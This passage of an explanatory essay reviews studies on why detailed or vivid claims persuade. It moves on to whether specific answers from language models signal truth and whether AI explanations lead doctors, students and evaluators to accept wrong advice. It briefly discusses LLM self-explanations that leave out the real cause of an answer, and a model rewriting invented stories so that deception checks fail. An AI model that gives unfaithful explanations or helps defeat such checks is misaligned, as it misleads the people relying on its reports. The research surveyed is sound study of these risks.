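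That is more encouraging than Taylor and Thompson's conclusion, but the true average is probably smaller. When Blondé and Girandola removed the outliers, the estimates fell to 0.17 and 0.22. They describe the findings as unchanged, which is fair in that the averages stayed above zero, but the effects shrank by more than 40%. They also left out experiments that reported a non-significant result without enough figures to calculate an effect, which would tend to push the average up.

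The results of the small studies in their sample also fall more on one side of the average, as they would if small studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. A formal test for this narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.07 for attitudes and 0.09 for intentions). Blondé and Girandola conclude that publication bias is unlikely, but that seems too confident.

The effects on attitudes also varied widely around the average, from −0.46 (in Frey and Eagly's study, among others) to 1.82. Fewer than half were statistically significant. Vividness had a larger effect in experiments where people remembered more of the message and where the topic was positive. The effect did not clearly depend on whether the images fitted the argument, which is some evidence against Smith and Shaffer's explanation.

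Most of these experiments asked people how they felt about a product or a health risk, and many asked whether they meant to buy something or change a habit. Few asked whether a factual claim was true. Someone can like an advertised product more without believing anything new about it.

### Trivial details from eyewitnesses

Detail can also persuade, even when it isn't vivid, by suggesting that the speaker knows what happened. In *Degree of Detail of Eyewitness Testimony and Mock Juror Judgments* (Bell and Loftus, 1988), participants acted as jurors and read about court cases in which two eyewitnesses contradicted each other. In a civil case about a car accident, the relative detail of the two accounts affected which witness the jurors believed and how they divided the blame. In a criminal case about a robbery and murder, the amount of detail in the prosecution witness's testimony affected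 judgements of guilt.

They followed this up in 1989 with experiments on details that hardly mattered to the case, which Brad Bell describes in *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?*. In one, college students read that a prosecution witness had identified the defendant as the culprit, while a defence witness said it was someone else. The culprit had dropped some things from the store. Some students read that the defence witness remembered only "a few store items". Others read that she remembered "a box of Milk Duds and a can of Diet Pepsi".

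When nobody asked the prosecution witness about the sweets and the drink, these details had no significant effect on the verdict. In another version, a lawyer asked her about them and she admitted that she couldn't remember. In that version, 47% of the jurors voted guilty if the defence witness had been vague, compared with 6% if she had named the items.

The jurors seem to have treated the details as evidence of a good memory. They judged that the defence witness had a better memory for the culprit's face when she named the items, although remembering a can of Diet Pepsi is not the same as remembering a face. The 1988 experiments also suggest this, since some jurors in them gave better memory as a reason for their decisions.

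This guess is sensible but may be wrong. Bell cites a 1981 study by Gary Wells and Michael Leippe, in which people who correctly identified a culprit remembered peripheral details less accurately. Perhaps a witness who studies the shopping has less time to study the face. If so, jurors who find a witness more credible for giving this kind of detail will sometimes trust the wrong one.

The drop from 47% to 6% is unusually large for this research, and later results are mixed. Heath, Grannemann and colleagues (1997), in *Effects of Detail in Eyewitness Testimony on Decisions by Mock Jurors*, ran a similar experiment about a convenience store robbery with 283 participants. Jurors rated a witness more highly for giving details when the opposing witness gave none. It made little difference whether the details were typical of such a store or unusual. Jones (1994), however, in *The Influence of Perceived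 Memory and Perceived Confidence of Eyewitnesses*, found that trivial detail had no effect on judgements of guilt or on how accurate, competent or consistent the witness seemed. In four more studies, Bell and a colleague found no significant effect on judgements of honesty.

The positive results all come from studies in which jurors could compare a witness who gave details with one who didn't. Details seem to matter most when they reveal a gap in the other witness's memory.

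### Photographs that prove nothing

A photograph can make a claim more believable even if the photo provides no evidence for the claim. In *Nonprobative photographs (or words) inflate truthiness*, Newman, Garry and colleagues (2012) showed students the names of celebrities, many of them obscure, and gave them about three seconds to judge a claim about each one. Half of the students judged the claim "This famous person is alive", and the other half judged "This famous person is dead". Some names came with a photo of the person at work, such as one of John Key, then prime minister of New Zealand, standing at a podium.

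A photo of an unfamiliar person made students more likely to answer "true", whether the claim was that the person was alive or dead. This happened with 92 students in New Zealand and again with 48 in Canada. If the photos had simply made people seem alive, they should have reduced belief in the "dead" claim. In a further experiment with 70 students, photos had the same effect on difficult trivia. One claim was that peaches and macadamias are botanical relatives from a single family, and it seemed truer beside a picture of macadamia nuts.

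Written descriptions persuaded people about as well as photos did. In an experiment with 54 students, Newman and colleagues replaced some of the photos with short descriptions. John Key, for example, was described as a white male political leader with short, straight brown hair and a podium. These details are specific and accurate, but they aren't evidence of whether he is dead, and they still made people more likely to answer "true".

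Newman and colleagues suggest that related details help people produce "pseudoevidence", meaning thoughts and images that seem to support a claim but don't. A participant in a later pilot study, thinking aloud about the macadamia nuts, decided the claim was probably true because "they kind of look like peaches". Related details may also make a claim easier to think about, and people may mistake that ease for evidence that the claim is true.

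The effect is small, though, and it depends on the set-up. *Truthiness and Falsiness of Trivia Claims Depend on Judgmental Contexts* (Newman, Garry and colleagues, 2015) reports eight more experiments. In the first three, each with over 200 people, participants judged some claims with related photos and some without. The photos raised belief by 0.13 to 0.20 standard deviations. In the fourth, where all 87 claims were false, related photos raised the average rating from 5.06 to 5.25 on a nine-point scale. The photos did not consistently affect how well people told true claims from false ones, so they mainly made people readier to say "true".

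In the last two experiments, with 301 people each, each participant saw photos with either all the claims or none, and the effect disappeared. It seems a claim with a photo feels easy to judge only when people also see claims without one. Unrelated photos could even lower belief, but only when participants saw no related ones.

Other researchers haven't always found the effect, even when people could compare. In *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, Nadarevic, Reber and colleagues (2020) asked 87 students in Oslo to rate statements with and without related pictures, and the pictures made no difference. Ratings in their experiments did depend on whether the source was credible and whether people had seen the statement before. In *Photographs and the Misinformation Effect*, a study of how misleading information changes memory, Bogart, Loftus and colleagues also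 found that photos did not increase "true" answers. When the effect does appear, it can last up to two days, according to The Jury Expert's *The Truthiness of Visual Evidence* (2013).

### Irrelevant neuroscience

In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Deena Weisberg and colleagues described 18 psychological findings and gave either a good explanation of each or a bad one that mostly restated the finding. One finding was that people tend to assume others know what they know. The bad explanation was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which explains nothing. Some versions added that brain scans had linked the effect to frontal lobe circuits. This was irrelevant because it didn't explain why those circuits would produce the mistake.

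The 81 participants without training in neuroscience could tell good explanations from bad ones. But adding irrelevant neuroscience raised their average rating of the bad ones from unsatisfying to slightly satisfying, while it had little effect on their rating of the good ones. Twenty-two students in a cognitive neuroscience course were also more satisfied when an explanation mentioned the brain. For the 48 experts, the irrelevant neuroscience didn't make bad explanations more satisfying, and it made good ones less satisfying.

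The explanations with neuroscience were also longer, so length could have contributed. Still, later experiments have mostly supported the result. Diego Fernandez-Duque and colleagues replicated it in 2015 and found that adding a picture of a brain made no further difference. In 2016, Emily Hopkins, Weisberg and Jordan Taylor found that people also preferred explanations in other sciences when these included irrelevant information from a more basic science, such as chemistry in an explanation of something biological.

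The evidence that brain pictures persuade people is much weaker than the evidence that words about the brain do. David McCabe and Alan Castel reported in 2008 that a brain image made the reasoning in a science article seem better, but Nadarevic and colleagues note that a large replication found little or no effect. If vividness were what persuaded people, the pictures should have worked at least as well as a dry phrase about the frontal lobe, which has the advantage of sounding like a cause.

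### Reasons with nothing in them

Many people cite a 1978 study by Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz as proof that people will agree to a request if given any reason at all. A researcher approached people at a university photocopier in New York and asked to go first. The researcher gave no reason, a real reason (being in a rush), or the reason that they had to make some copies, which is true of anyone who wants to use a photocopier. A request counted as small if the researcher had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and as large if they had more.

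| Share who agreed | Small request | Large request |
|---|---|---|
| No reason | 60% (9 of 15) | 24% (6 of 25) |
| Empty reason | 93% (14 of 15) | 24% (6 of 25) |
| Real reason | 94% (15 of 16) | 42% (10 of 24) |

For small requests, the empty reason did as well as the real one. Langer and colleagues thought people were responding to the form of the request without paying attention to its content. For large requests, the empty reason made no difference, presumably because people had more to lose and paid attention.

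The popular version usually leaves out the second column and how small the study was. The famous result is a gap of five people between two groups of 15. Even if the empty reason had no effect, a gap at least that wide would turn up by chance about 8% of the time. When Valerie Folkes partly repeated the study in 1985, she found that the content of the reason mattered even for small favours. People were less willing to help someone who simply didn't want to wait, which suggests they were listening to the reason.

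Agreeing to a favour is also different from believing a claim. Someone who lets a stranger copy five pages loses a minute or so, and may do it just to be polite.

### Which parts of the popular idea hold up?

Nisbett and Ross were probably right that vivid information can sway people more than it should. But vividness alone makes a message only slightly more persuasive on average, and in some experiments it made the message less convincing. Pictures that give no evidence for a claim can make people slightly more likely to believe it, mostly when people are guessing and can compare it with claims that have no picture.

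Details are more persuasive when they seem to show that someone knows the facts, or when they seem to explain something. The Diet Pepsi suggested a good memory and the frontal lobe suggested a mechanism, though neither detail is especially vivid. The neuroscience result has the strongest replication record of the cases here. The eyewitness result is more dramatic but less dependable. The photocopier study is weak evidence because it was small and measured something far from a judgement about truth.

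These inferences are often reasonable, but the jurors and students went wrong because the details they saw were irrelevant to the question. Nobody in these experiments was judging a machine, and people may draw different conclusions about a computer's memory or expertise than about a witness's.

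## When is detail a good sign that a claim is true?

The jurors who believed the witness with the Diet Pepsi treated detail as a sign of truth, which often works. People who lived through an event usually remember what they saw, where they were and when things happened, so they can describe it more fully than someone who is making it up. Inventing details is also risky, because another person could check any name or time a liar gives. For both reasons, detail is more common in true accounts than in false ones, at least when people talk about their own past, but neither reason obviously applies to a language model.

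### Judging honesty by detail alone

People are bad at spotting lies. In research covering more than 24,000 people, they correctly told lies from truths about 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Most of the signs they look for, such as averted eyes, barely differ between liars and honest people. Detail is one of the few exceptions, because honest people tend to give more of it.

In *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested whether people detect lies better when they judge only detail. In two of their nine studies, participants read students' statements about what they had just done on campus. Half were true, and the rest came from students who had acted out stealing an exam and were pretending to have done something ordinary. Some participants rated how truthful each statement was, and their ratings classified only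 50% to 52% of the statements correctly. Others rated only how detailed each statement was, without knowing that the study was about lying, and their ratings classified 65% to 67% correctly.

Another study tested the method in live interviews. Four interviewers questioned 44 students, scored each account for detail from 0 to 10, and believed anyone who scored 6 or more. They were right about 21 of the 23 honest students and 14 of the 21 liars.

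Later work has been less favorable to the method. In *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025) repeated two of the studies with 549 people. In *Does (Biasing) Nonverbal Information Deteriorate the Accuracy of the Take-the-Best Heuristic*, Lob, Chakir and colleagues (2024) tested whether the method still works when people can see the speaker.

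| Share of judgements that were right | Detail alone | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Verschuere and colleagues, no cut-off score | 58.9% | 54.3% (four signs, including detail) |
| Verschuere and colleagues, with a cut-off score | 66.4% | 59.1% (four signs) |
| Zickfeld and Elbæk, no cut-off score | 62.4% | 64.2% (four signs) |
| Zickfeld and Elbæk, with a cut-off score | 67.0% | 64.2% (four signs) |
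| Lob and colleagues, text or video | 60.9% | 52.6% (any sign) |
| Lob and colleagues, video, ordinary eye contact | 83.5% | 57.1% (any sign) |
| Lob and colleagues, video, misleading eye contact | 59.5% | 56.8% (any sign) |

In the version with a cut-off score, the advantage shrank from seven points to three. Zickfeld and Elbæk count this as a successful replication, but by their own calculation the data were only 1.2 times as likely if there was a real difference as if there was none. This weakens the case for ignoring other signs more than the case for using detail, since the comparison group was judging detail too.

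The last row of the table covers videos that Lob and colleagues had picked in which honest speakers looked away and liars kept eye contact. They conclude that this misleading behaviour influenced people who were supposed to judge only detail. That may be right, but detail was also a weaker sign of honesty in those videos. The original interviewers had given the honest speakers an average of 6.5 for detail and the liars 4.5, compared with 7.0 and 3.0 in the other set.

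Counting details by computer also works to some extent. *Honesty repeats itself* (2024) reports that the total number of details, whether counted by software or by human coders, could separate honest accounts from false ones in eight earlier datasets. However, Verschuere and colleagues warn that their liars had been instructed to lie, and that people with more to lose might add details to seem credible. Liars can also borrow real details from something that happened to them on another day.

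### How much should detail change someone's mind?

The likelihood ratio measures how much more often detail comes with true claims than with false ones:

likelihood ratio = P(this much detail, if the claim is true) / P(this much detail, if the claim is false).

A reader can update a belief by multiplying the odds that the claim is true by this ratio. If an AI system is right on 70 of every 100 questions of some kind, the odds that an answer is right are 70 to 30. If the ratio is 3, a detailed answer raises the odds to 210 to 30, or about 88%. If the ratio is 1.05, the odds become 73.5 to 30, or about 71%, so the reader has learned almost nothing. If the ratio is below 1, detail should make the reader less confident.

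In the live interviews, 91% of the honest students and 33% of the liars scored six or more for detail, a ratio of about 2.7. Someone who was 70% sure that a student was honest should have become about 86% sure after hearing a detailed account. A thin account was stronger evidence of lying than a detailed one was of honesty. Only 9% of the honest students gave a thin account, compared with 67% of the liars, so hearing one should have lowered the 70% to about 23%. These figures are rough because they come from only 44 people.

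A very detailed answer can still be weak evidence that a claim is true. If 98% of a model's right answers and 93% of its wrong ones come with a paragraph of specifics, such paragraphs are only 1.05 times as common among right answers as among wrong ones, however precise they are. A bare answer from the same model would be reason to doubt the claim, because only 2% of right answers and 7% of wrong ones lack specifics. It would lower a 70% chance that the claim is true to 40%, but readers would rarely see a bare answer.

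### Why people like narrow estimates

Narrow numerical ranges are a simple case of specificity. For *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (1997), Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster had students answer 42 general-knowledge questions, such as the height of Mount Everest, with either a range or a best guess and a margin of error. Narrower ranges went with smaller errors, with average correlations between 0.71 and 0.82 in three experiments. Some of the correlation probably comes from the questions themselves, since both ranges and errors will be larger for a mountain's height in feet than for the date of an invention. Still, precision seems to be a reasonable guide to how far off someone is likely to be.

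The narrowness of a range is a poor guide to whether it contains the truth. In one experiment, students gave ranges that they were supposed to be 95% sure of, but only 43% of the ranges contained the right answer. The median student would have had to make the ranges 17 times as wide to be right 95% of the time.

People may give such narrow ranges partly because other people like them. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995), Yaniv and Foster asked people to rank estimates of uncertain quantities. One was the number of countries in the United Nations in 1987, which was 159. About 90% preferred "140 to 150" to "50 to 300", although only the second range contains 159.

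The people choosing had already been given the right answer, so they knew which range contained it. Yaniv and Foster explain the choice as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. They measure inaccuracy as the distance from the middle of the range to the truth, divided by the width of the range. The middle of the narrow range is off by 14 and the width is 10, which gives 1.4. The middle of the wide range is off by 16 and the width is 250, which gives about 0.06. The wide estimate does far better on this measure, but it gives very little information about the UN. The middle of the narrow range is also slightly closer to the right answer, 159, so someone who needed a single number would have been better off with the narrow estimate, even though its range didn't contain the answer.

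Yaniv and Foster also point out that a listener can see at once how precise an estimate is, but usually finds out only later whether it was right. This rewards speakers for being more precise than they should be. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that people often gave answers more precise than their own confidence justified, particularly when they knew little about the subject. Being able to say "don't know" let people avoid choosing between an answer they didn't trust and one too vague to be useful.

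Researchers often call it overconfidence when people choose a precise answer over a safer one, but an essay co-written by the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern argues that this can be a sensible way to guess. Someone asked who will win the Republican nomination might say "Trump" rather than "Trump or DeSantis" because it is more informative, even though it is more likely to be wrong. This is a good defence of the speaker, who may know that the guess could be wrong, but it doesn't help a listener who takes the precise answer as a sign that the speaker is sure.

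### Specifics from a language model

Detail stops being useful evidence when liars can add it easily. Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere, two of whom worked on the original honesty studies, showed this in *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (2025). They used 505 stories about personal events, roughly half of them invented. Ratings of detail separated the true stories from the invented ones only weakly, with an AUC of 0.58. After a language model rewrote the invented stories to mislead readers who rely on detail, the AUC was 0.50, no better than guessing. The rewritten stories were still about a third shorter than the true ones, so added length can't explain the result.

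A model answering a factual question doesn't have a liar's reasons to be vague either. It has no memory of the event and no fear of getting caught, and an exact date is hardly harder to generate than a rough one. When Kim and colleagues asked ChatGPT to defend the cockroach answer, it supplied a date and a spacecraft.

A small unsupported detail can make an otherwise true sentence false. In February 2023, Google's chatbot Bard said in a demonstration that the James Webb Space Telescope took the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. Other telescopes had done so nearly two decades earlier, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value after the mistake drew attention. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, point out that the claim would have been true if Bard had said only that the telescope had taken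 pictures of such planets.

#### Longer answers

In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), Zhao, Liu and colleagues tested whether longer answers contain a larger share of errors. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for biographies of 183 people at lengths from 100 to 500 words. An automated checker then split each biography into separate facts and searched Wikipedia and Google results for support. It found support for 94.5% of the facts at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at about 500. For 140 other topics, such as Hendra virus, the supported share fell only from 98.1% to 96.9%.

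If a 500-word biography contains much the same facts as the 100-word one and then adds more, the added facts must be wrong about 10.5% of the time, nearly twice the rate in the short version. Zhao and colleagues think the model gives its highest-confidence facts first and less certain ones later. To test whether early mistakes also cause later ones, they altered facts in the opening sentence of each biography, for example by changing Harrison Ford's birth date from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943, and had the model continue. The rest of the biography was about as accurate as before (91.2% compared with 90.8%).

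Their checker counts a fact as wrong if it can't find support for it. Some of the decline could come from true facts that are too obscure to find, which are probably more common in long biographies. The decline is also small enough that a longer answer usually contains many more correct facts. But it also has both more facts that could be wrong and a higher error rate per fact. For a reader who needs the whole text to be right, the earlier calculation, which used a fixed 95% for each of ten statements, therefore understates the risk of an error in a long answer.

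#### More specific answers

Goren and colleagues studied specificity more directly. They had five models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, write long factual answers, split them into claims, and assign a confidence level to each one. If the level was low, the model replaced the claim with a vaguer version to which it assigned higher confidence. For example, an exact date of birth might become a year.

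To compare this with simply deleting doubtful claims, the researchers needed to measure how much information was left. They scored a claim by how far it narrows down the things it could be about:

information = 1 − log(number that fit the claim) / log(number of that type).

Wikidata, a public database, lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores about 0.39, "born in England" about 0.28, and "is a person" zero.

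Making claims vaguer left fewer errors than deleting them when both methods kept the same amount of information. Averaged over different amounts of information, the error rate was about 21% lower for biographies and 13% lower for other topics. The largest improvement was 36%, for GPT-5.2's biographies. The conjunction rule guaranteed some improvement over the original answers. More usefully, the models' stated confidence was good enough to identify which details to make vaguer. A reader of the original answer would have seen doubtful and reliable dates written in the same way.

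Goren and colleagues also report that people and AI judges generally preferred the edited answers, though how strongly depended on the model. This is more hopeful than the UN example, perhaps because the edits removed only doubtful details and left most of the answer specific.

#### What is the likelihood ratio?

None of these experiments measured the ratio of how often a model's right answers contain a given amount of detail to how often its wrong answers do. Zhao and colleagues controlled length by asking for it, so their results don't show whether an answer that is long without such a request is more likely to be wrong. To estimate the ratio, researchers could collect a model's right and wrong answers to similar questions, score how specific each one is, and compare the two groups. The ratio for detailed answers would probably differ between models and subjects. It would be above 1 for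 a model that becomes vaguer when its confidence is low, close to 1 for a model that writes equally specific paragraphs about everything, and below 1 for a model that elaborates more when its answer is weak.

The content of the details may be more informative than their number. A wrong answer has to fit with the true facts around it, so a long defence of one has more chances to contradict itself or include something the reader knows is false. There is some indirect evidence that readers can use such errors to judge answers. In Palod and colleagues' exam-problem study, after-the-fact justifications raised acceptance of right answers more than of wrong ones.

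One wrong detail is only weak evidence that the others are wrong, however. In biographies written by GPT-4o, Zhao and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.1 between errors in consecutive facts, and almost none between errors in facts further apart. If 9% of facts are wrong overall, a fact that follows a wrong one would be wrong roughly 18% of the time, so most such facts would still be right.

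### Do detailed explanations give the model's real reasons?

Detail might also be a sign of faithfulness, if a model that describes its reasons at length is more likely to mention the ones that mattered. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) reports the broadest test so far, covering 75 models from 13 families.

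The researchers inserted a random adjective or adverb into a question and checked whether the model's answer changed. If it did, the word had affected the answer, so a faithful explanation should mention it. In one question, a text described an older man sweeping the ground while someone else entered a building, and the model had to decide whether the man was outdoors. Qwen2.5-72B gave a 99.8% probability that the text didn't settle this. When the researchers changed "building" to "greyish building", it gave a 93.8% probability that he was outdoors. Its explanation was that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, and it didn't mention "greyish".

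A very long explanation can do well on a simple version of this test without being informative. If a model repeats the whole question, it will mention every word that mattered and every word that didn't. Siegel and colleagues therefore counted how often explanations mentioned each kind of word. Dividing the rate for words that mattered by the rate for words that didn't gives another likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly a mention suggests that a word mattered.

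They also asked for explanations ranging from "very concise" to "very comprehensive". More comprehensive explanations tended to include more of the words that mattered, but also more of the ones that didn't. Larger models handled this trade-off better than smaller ones in the same family, and models that were more accurate on the tasks also gave more faithful explanations.

An explanation's mention of a word can still be weak evidence that the word affected the answer when few words do. On one set of common-sense questions, only 1.4% of the inserted words changed Qwen's answer. If its explanations were three times as likely to mention a word that mattered as one that didn't, a mentioned word would still have only about a 4% chance of having mattered. The chance should be higher for a question's original words, which are there for a reason.

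It's also unclear whether the larger models are better at reporting their reasons. The tasks were mostly common-sense problems, where the most convincing reason is often the real one. Base models, which hadn't been trained to follow instructions, were imitating explanations written by people, yet they scored about as well overall as models explaining themselves. Siegel and colleagues suggest that a capable model could score well because it solves such problems the way a person would expect, even if its explanation is only a plausible story. The models date from early 2025 or before, and the test didn't cover cases where a model has something to gain by hiding its reasons.

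## Do explanations make people follow wrong AI recommendations?

Many AI systems recommend a choice, such as which drug to prescribe or which application to reject, and leave the decision to a person. Designers often add explanations so that the person can catch the AI's mistakes. Researchers test whether this works by comparing people who see only the recommendations with people who also see explanations.

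In the best-known early test, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues asked people to judge whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative, or to answer reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. An AI recommended an answer and showed its confidence, and some participants also got an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation usually highlighted words that had counted towards the AI's answer, and sometimes also words that had counted towards the other answer. Some explanations came from human experts.

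Bansal and colleagues found that people working with an AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations didn't improve their results further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. In earlier studies where explanations seemed to help, people could raise their scores just by agreeing with the AI more often. To prevent this, the researchers used an AI that was about as accurate as the participants.

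An explanation may not need to contain information to gain people's trust. In 2019, Malin Eiband and colleagues adapted the photocopier experiment, in which a request came with an empty reason, to software. Thirty people used a prototype that gave food advice with a real explanation, a placebo explanation with no information, or no explanation. Trust ratings were similar for the placebo and real explanations. But each group had only about ten people, so the study could easily have missed a difference. It also measured how people felt about the system rather than whether they followed bad advice.

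*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) similarly used a placebo text and found that confidence rose because a text was present, regardless of what it said. However, the judges were language models, so this is only weak evidence about people.

### Medical students choosing a drug

For *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) recruited 257 medical students in Wuhan, who made 3,855 decisions in total. Each question described a patient and offered five drugs, only one of which was correct. Students spread 100 points over the drugs to show how likely they thought each was to be correct, read advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and then spread the points again. They earned more money for putting points on the correct drug.

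The AI was right 73% of the time, and the students had scored about 62% on similar questions by themselves. Half of the students saw only the AI's recommendation, and the rest also saw a paragraph of reasons for it. For a man who had previously had a heart attack, for example, the paragraph compared his cholesterol and triglyceride readings with the recommended limits to justify choosing atorvastatin over fenofibrate.

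When the AI was right, explanations raised the average share of points on the correct drug from 87.4% to 93.7%. When it was wrong, they lowered that share from 14.3% to 9.4%. The effect depended heavily on whether a student's first choice had been right.

| First choice | AI's advice | Points on the right drug, no explanation | Points on the right drug, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 96.2% | 96.8% |
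| Right | Wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Explanations did the most harm to students who had the right answer before receiving wrong advice. But most of the harm to those students came from the advice itself, since even without an explanation they ended up with only about a third of their points on the drug they had originally favoured.

Averaged over right and wrong advice, explanations raised the share of points on the correct drug from about 68% to 71%. Copying the AI every time would have scored 73%. If the benefit of explaining right advice and the harm of explaining wrong advice stayed the same size with a less accurate AI, explanations would do net harm if the AI were right less than about 44% of the time.

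Explanations don't seem to have made the students better at telling good advice from bad. Khanna and colleagues calculated how accurate each student would have to think the AI was for their change of mind to make sense. Without explanations, students moved further than a 73% accuracy rate would justify in 78.2% of cases when the AI was right and 69.6% when it was wrong. With explanations, those shares rose to 83.7% and 76.6%. If each of these cases counts as accepting the advice, discrimination (*d′*) barely changes, from 0.27 to 0.26, while response bias (*c*) shifts towards agreeing, from −0.65 to −0.85.

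Students also became more certain of their answers when the AI was wrong. On a scale where 1 means putting every point on one drug, their average certainty rose from 0.840 to 0.886 after wrong advice and from 0.890 to 0.922 after right advice.

Khanna and colleagues go further and argue that explanations made students worse at telling right advice from wrong, because explanations increased the size of students' revisions more after wrong advice than after right advice. This measure is doubtful because students made bigger revisions after wrong advice even without explanations. That was probably because right advice often confirmed what they already thought, leaving them little to revise.

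Their warning about probabilities also needs some care. Some students saw a single recommendation, and others saw the AI's top two choices with a percentage for each. When the AI was wrong, explanations caused a drop of 6.6 points with percentages and 3.1 without. Going by the reported margins of error, that difference could easily be due to chance, though Khanna and colleagues take it as a sign that showing uncertainty backfires. Among students who saw an explanation, those who also saw percentages still put more points on the right drug (11.6%) than those who saw a single recommendation (7.3%).

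### Laypeople and doctors looking at skin

Medical students can at least compare an explanation with what they have learned. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), Xu, Hu and colleagues tested doctors, who can also do this, and people who mostly can't. A version of the study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026.

In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training looked at twelve photographs and decided whether each showed a harmless mole or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Everyone saw an AI's predictions, ten of which were right. One group got only the prediction and the AI's confidence. Others also got a heat map of the areas that had influenced the prediction, a set of similar images, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images.

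| Change in laypeople's accuracy with the AI's help | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| With heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| With similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| With written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

There were only two possible answers, so anyone who answered incorrectly when the AI was wrong had agreed with its mistake. Compared with the prediction alone, the written explanation increased agreement by 4.8 points when the AI was right and by 6.5 points when it was wrong. The explanation seems to have made people more willing to agree with the AI, with no sign that it helped them tell right advice from wrong. The extra harm from wrong advice was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.035).

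Written explanations still gave the largest average gain in accuracy, 7.7 points, because the AI was right five times out of six. Given these effects, written explanations would help more than the prediction alone only if the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. Across all the groups, laypeople's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%, below the AI's 83.3%.

One example shows how an explanation can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation. The AI had called an unusual but harmless mole a melanoma, with the explanation that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Dermatologists do use asymmetry as a warning sign, and the mole did look somewhat uneven. Xu and colleagues found that the explanations rarely included invented features. More often, they applied real criteria to features that were only partly present or hard to see.

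#### Are doctors immune?

In the second experiment, 153 primary care doctors had to name the disease in each picture without a list of options. The AI was right about 79% of the time. Its wrong predictions had almost no effect on the doctors' accuracy, with or without explanations. Xu and colleagues conclude that the doctors' expertise protected them.

That conclusion is stronger than the data support. Without help, the doctors' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could hardly fall. A doctor who replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one would appear as resilient as a doctor who ignored the AI.

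Xu and colleagues also compared the doctors with 320 medical students on the same task and found more "deferential" people among the students. They counted someone as deferential if the AI was also right on every image that person diagnosed correctly. But at 11.5% accuracy, roughly three-quarters of doctors would miss every image the AI got wrong even without seeing its advice. The measure therefore doesn't distinguish deferring to the AI from not knowing the answer.

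The same definition applied whether doctors saw the AI's advice before or after making their own diagnosis, so comparing the two orders is more informative. Seeing the advice first raised the share of deferential doctors by 19 percentage points in the group with written explanations, more than in any other group. But the 153 doctors were spread over eight groups, so a 19-point difference is about four people.

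Written explanations raised the doctors' accuracy by 17.7 points and predictions alone raised it by 25.8, although the difference could be due to chance. The explanations may also have helped doctors judge how accurate they were, since the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without AI. Explanations can also improve doctors' diagnoses, as Spitzer (2026) found with step-by-step reasoning in radiology, and some of the conditions for this are fairly well understood.

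### Reasons to turn down an idea

The drug and skin questions had right answers. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) studied a decision that depends more on judgement. In the study, 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions while screening 48 real entries to a health project competition run by MIT Solve, which supports ventures with a social purpose. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 were experts and 156 were community volunteers. Some worked alone, some saw a language model's recommendation to pass or reject each entry, and some saw the same recommendation with written reasons.

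A recommendation counts as wrong here if it disagrees with a separate panel of four experts, who could themselves have misjudged an idea's future. By that standard, recommendations improved the evaluators' decisions only when they came without reasons. In *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, a report on the research, Wright (2026) adds that the reasons made evaluators especially likely to follow advice to reject, including when the panel would have let the entry through.

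The explanations don't seem to have made people much more likely to agree with the AI overall. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's summary of the research, reports that evaluators who never saw the AI's recommendations agreed with it 54% of the time, compared with roughly 75% in both groups that did see them. So the recommendation itself accounts for most of the rise. The written reasons mainly changed which mistakes people made. People let fewer weak ideas through but also turned down more of the promising ones. In signal detection terms, they became more inclined to reject entries, not better at telling strong ones from weak ones.

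Rejections may be easier to argue for because one serious flaw can be enough to reject a proposal, while a case for accepting it has to address every possible flaw. A busy evaluator may also find it safer to say no. That caution could hurt a competition, which can review a weak entry again after letting it through but will probably never see a rejected one again. The same caution might be useful to a bank screening payments for fraud.

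### Less checking, or more faith in the AI?

Researchers have proposed two main reasons why an explanation might lead someone to follow bad advice. The first is that it reduces effort, because someone who gets a paragraph of reasons with a "reject" can read that instead of the proposal. In the passage Wright quotes, the researchers blame explanations for "substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

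Their evidence is that evaluators with explanations made fewer "productive overrides", meaning correct decisions to go against the AI. That fits the effort account but doesn't establish it, because an evaluator could read the whole proposal, think hard about the AI's reasons, and still be persuaded. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found signs that people took longer to decide when explanations were more persuasive. They may have spent the extra time reading the explanation rather than checking the answer, so decision time alone can't show whether the effort account is right.

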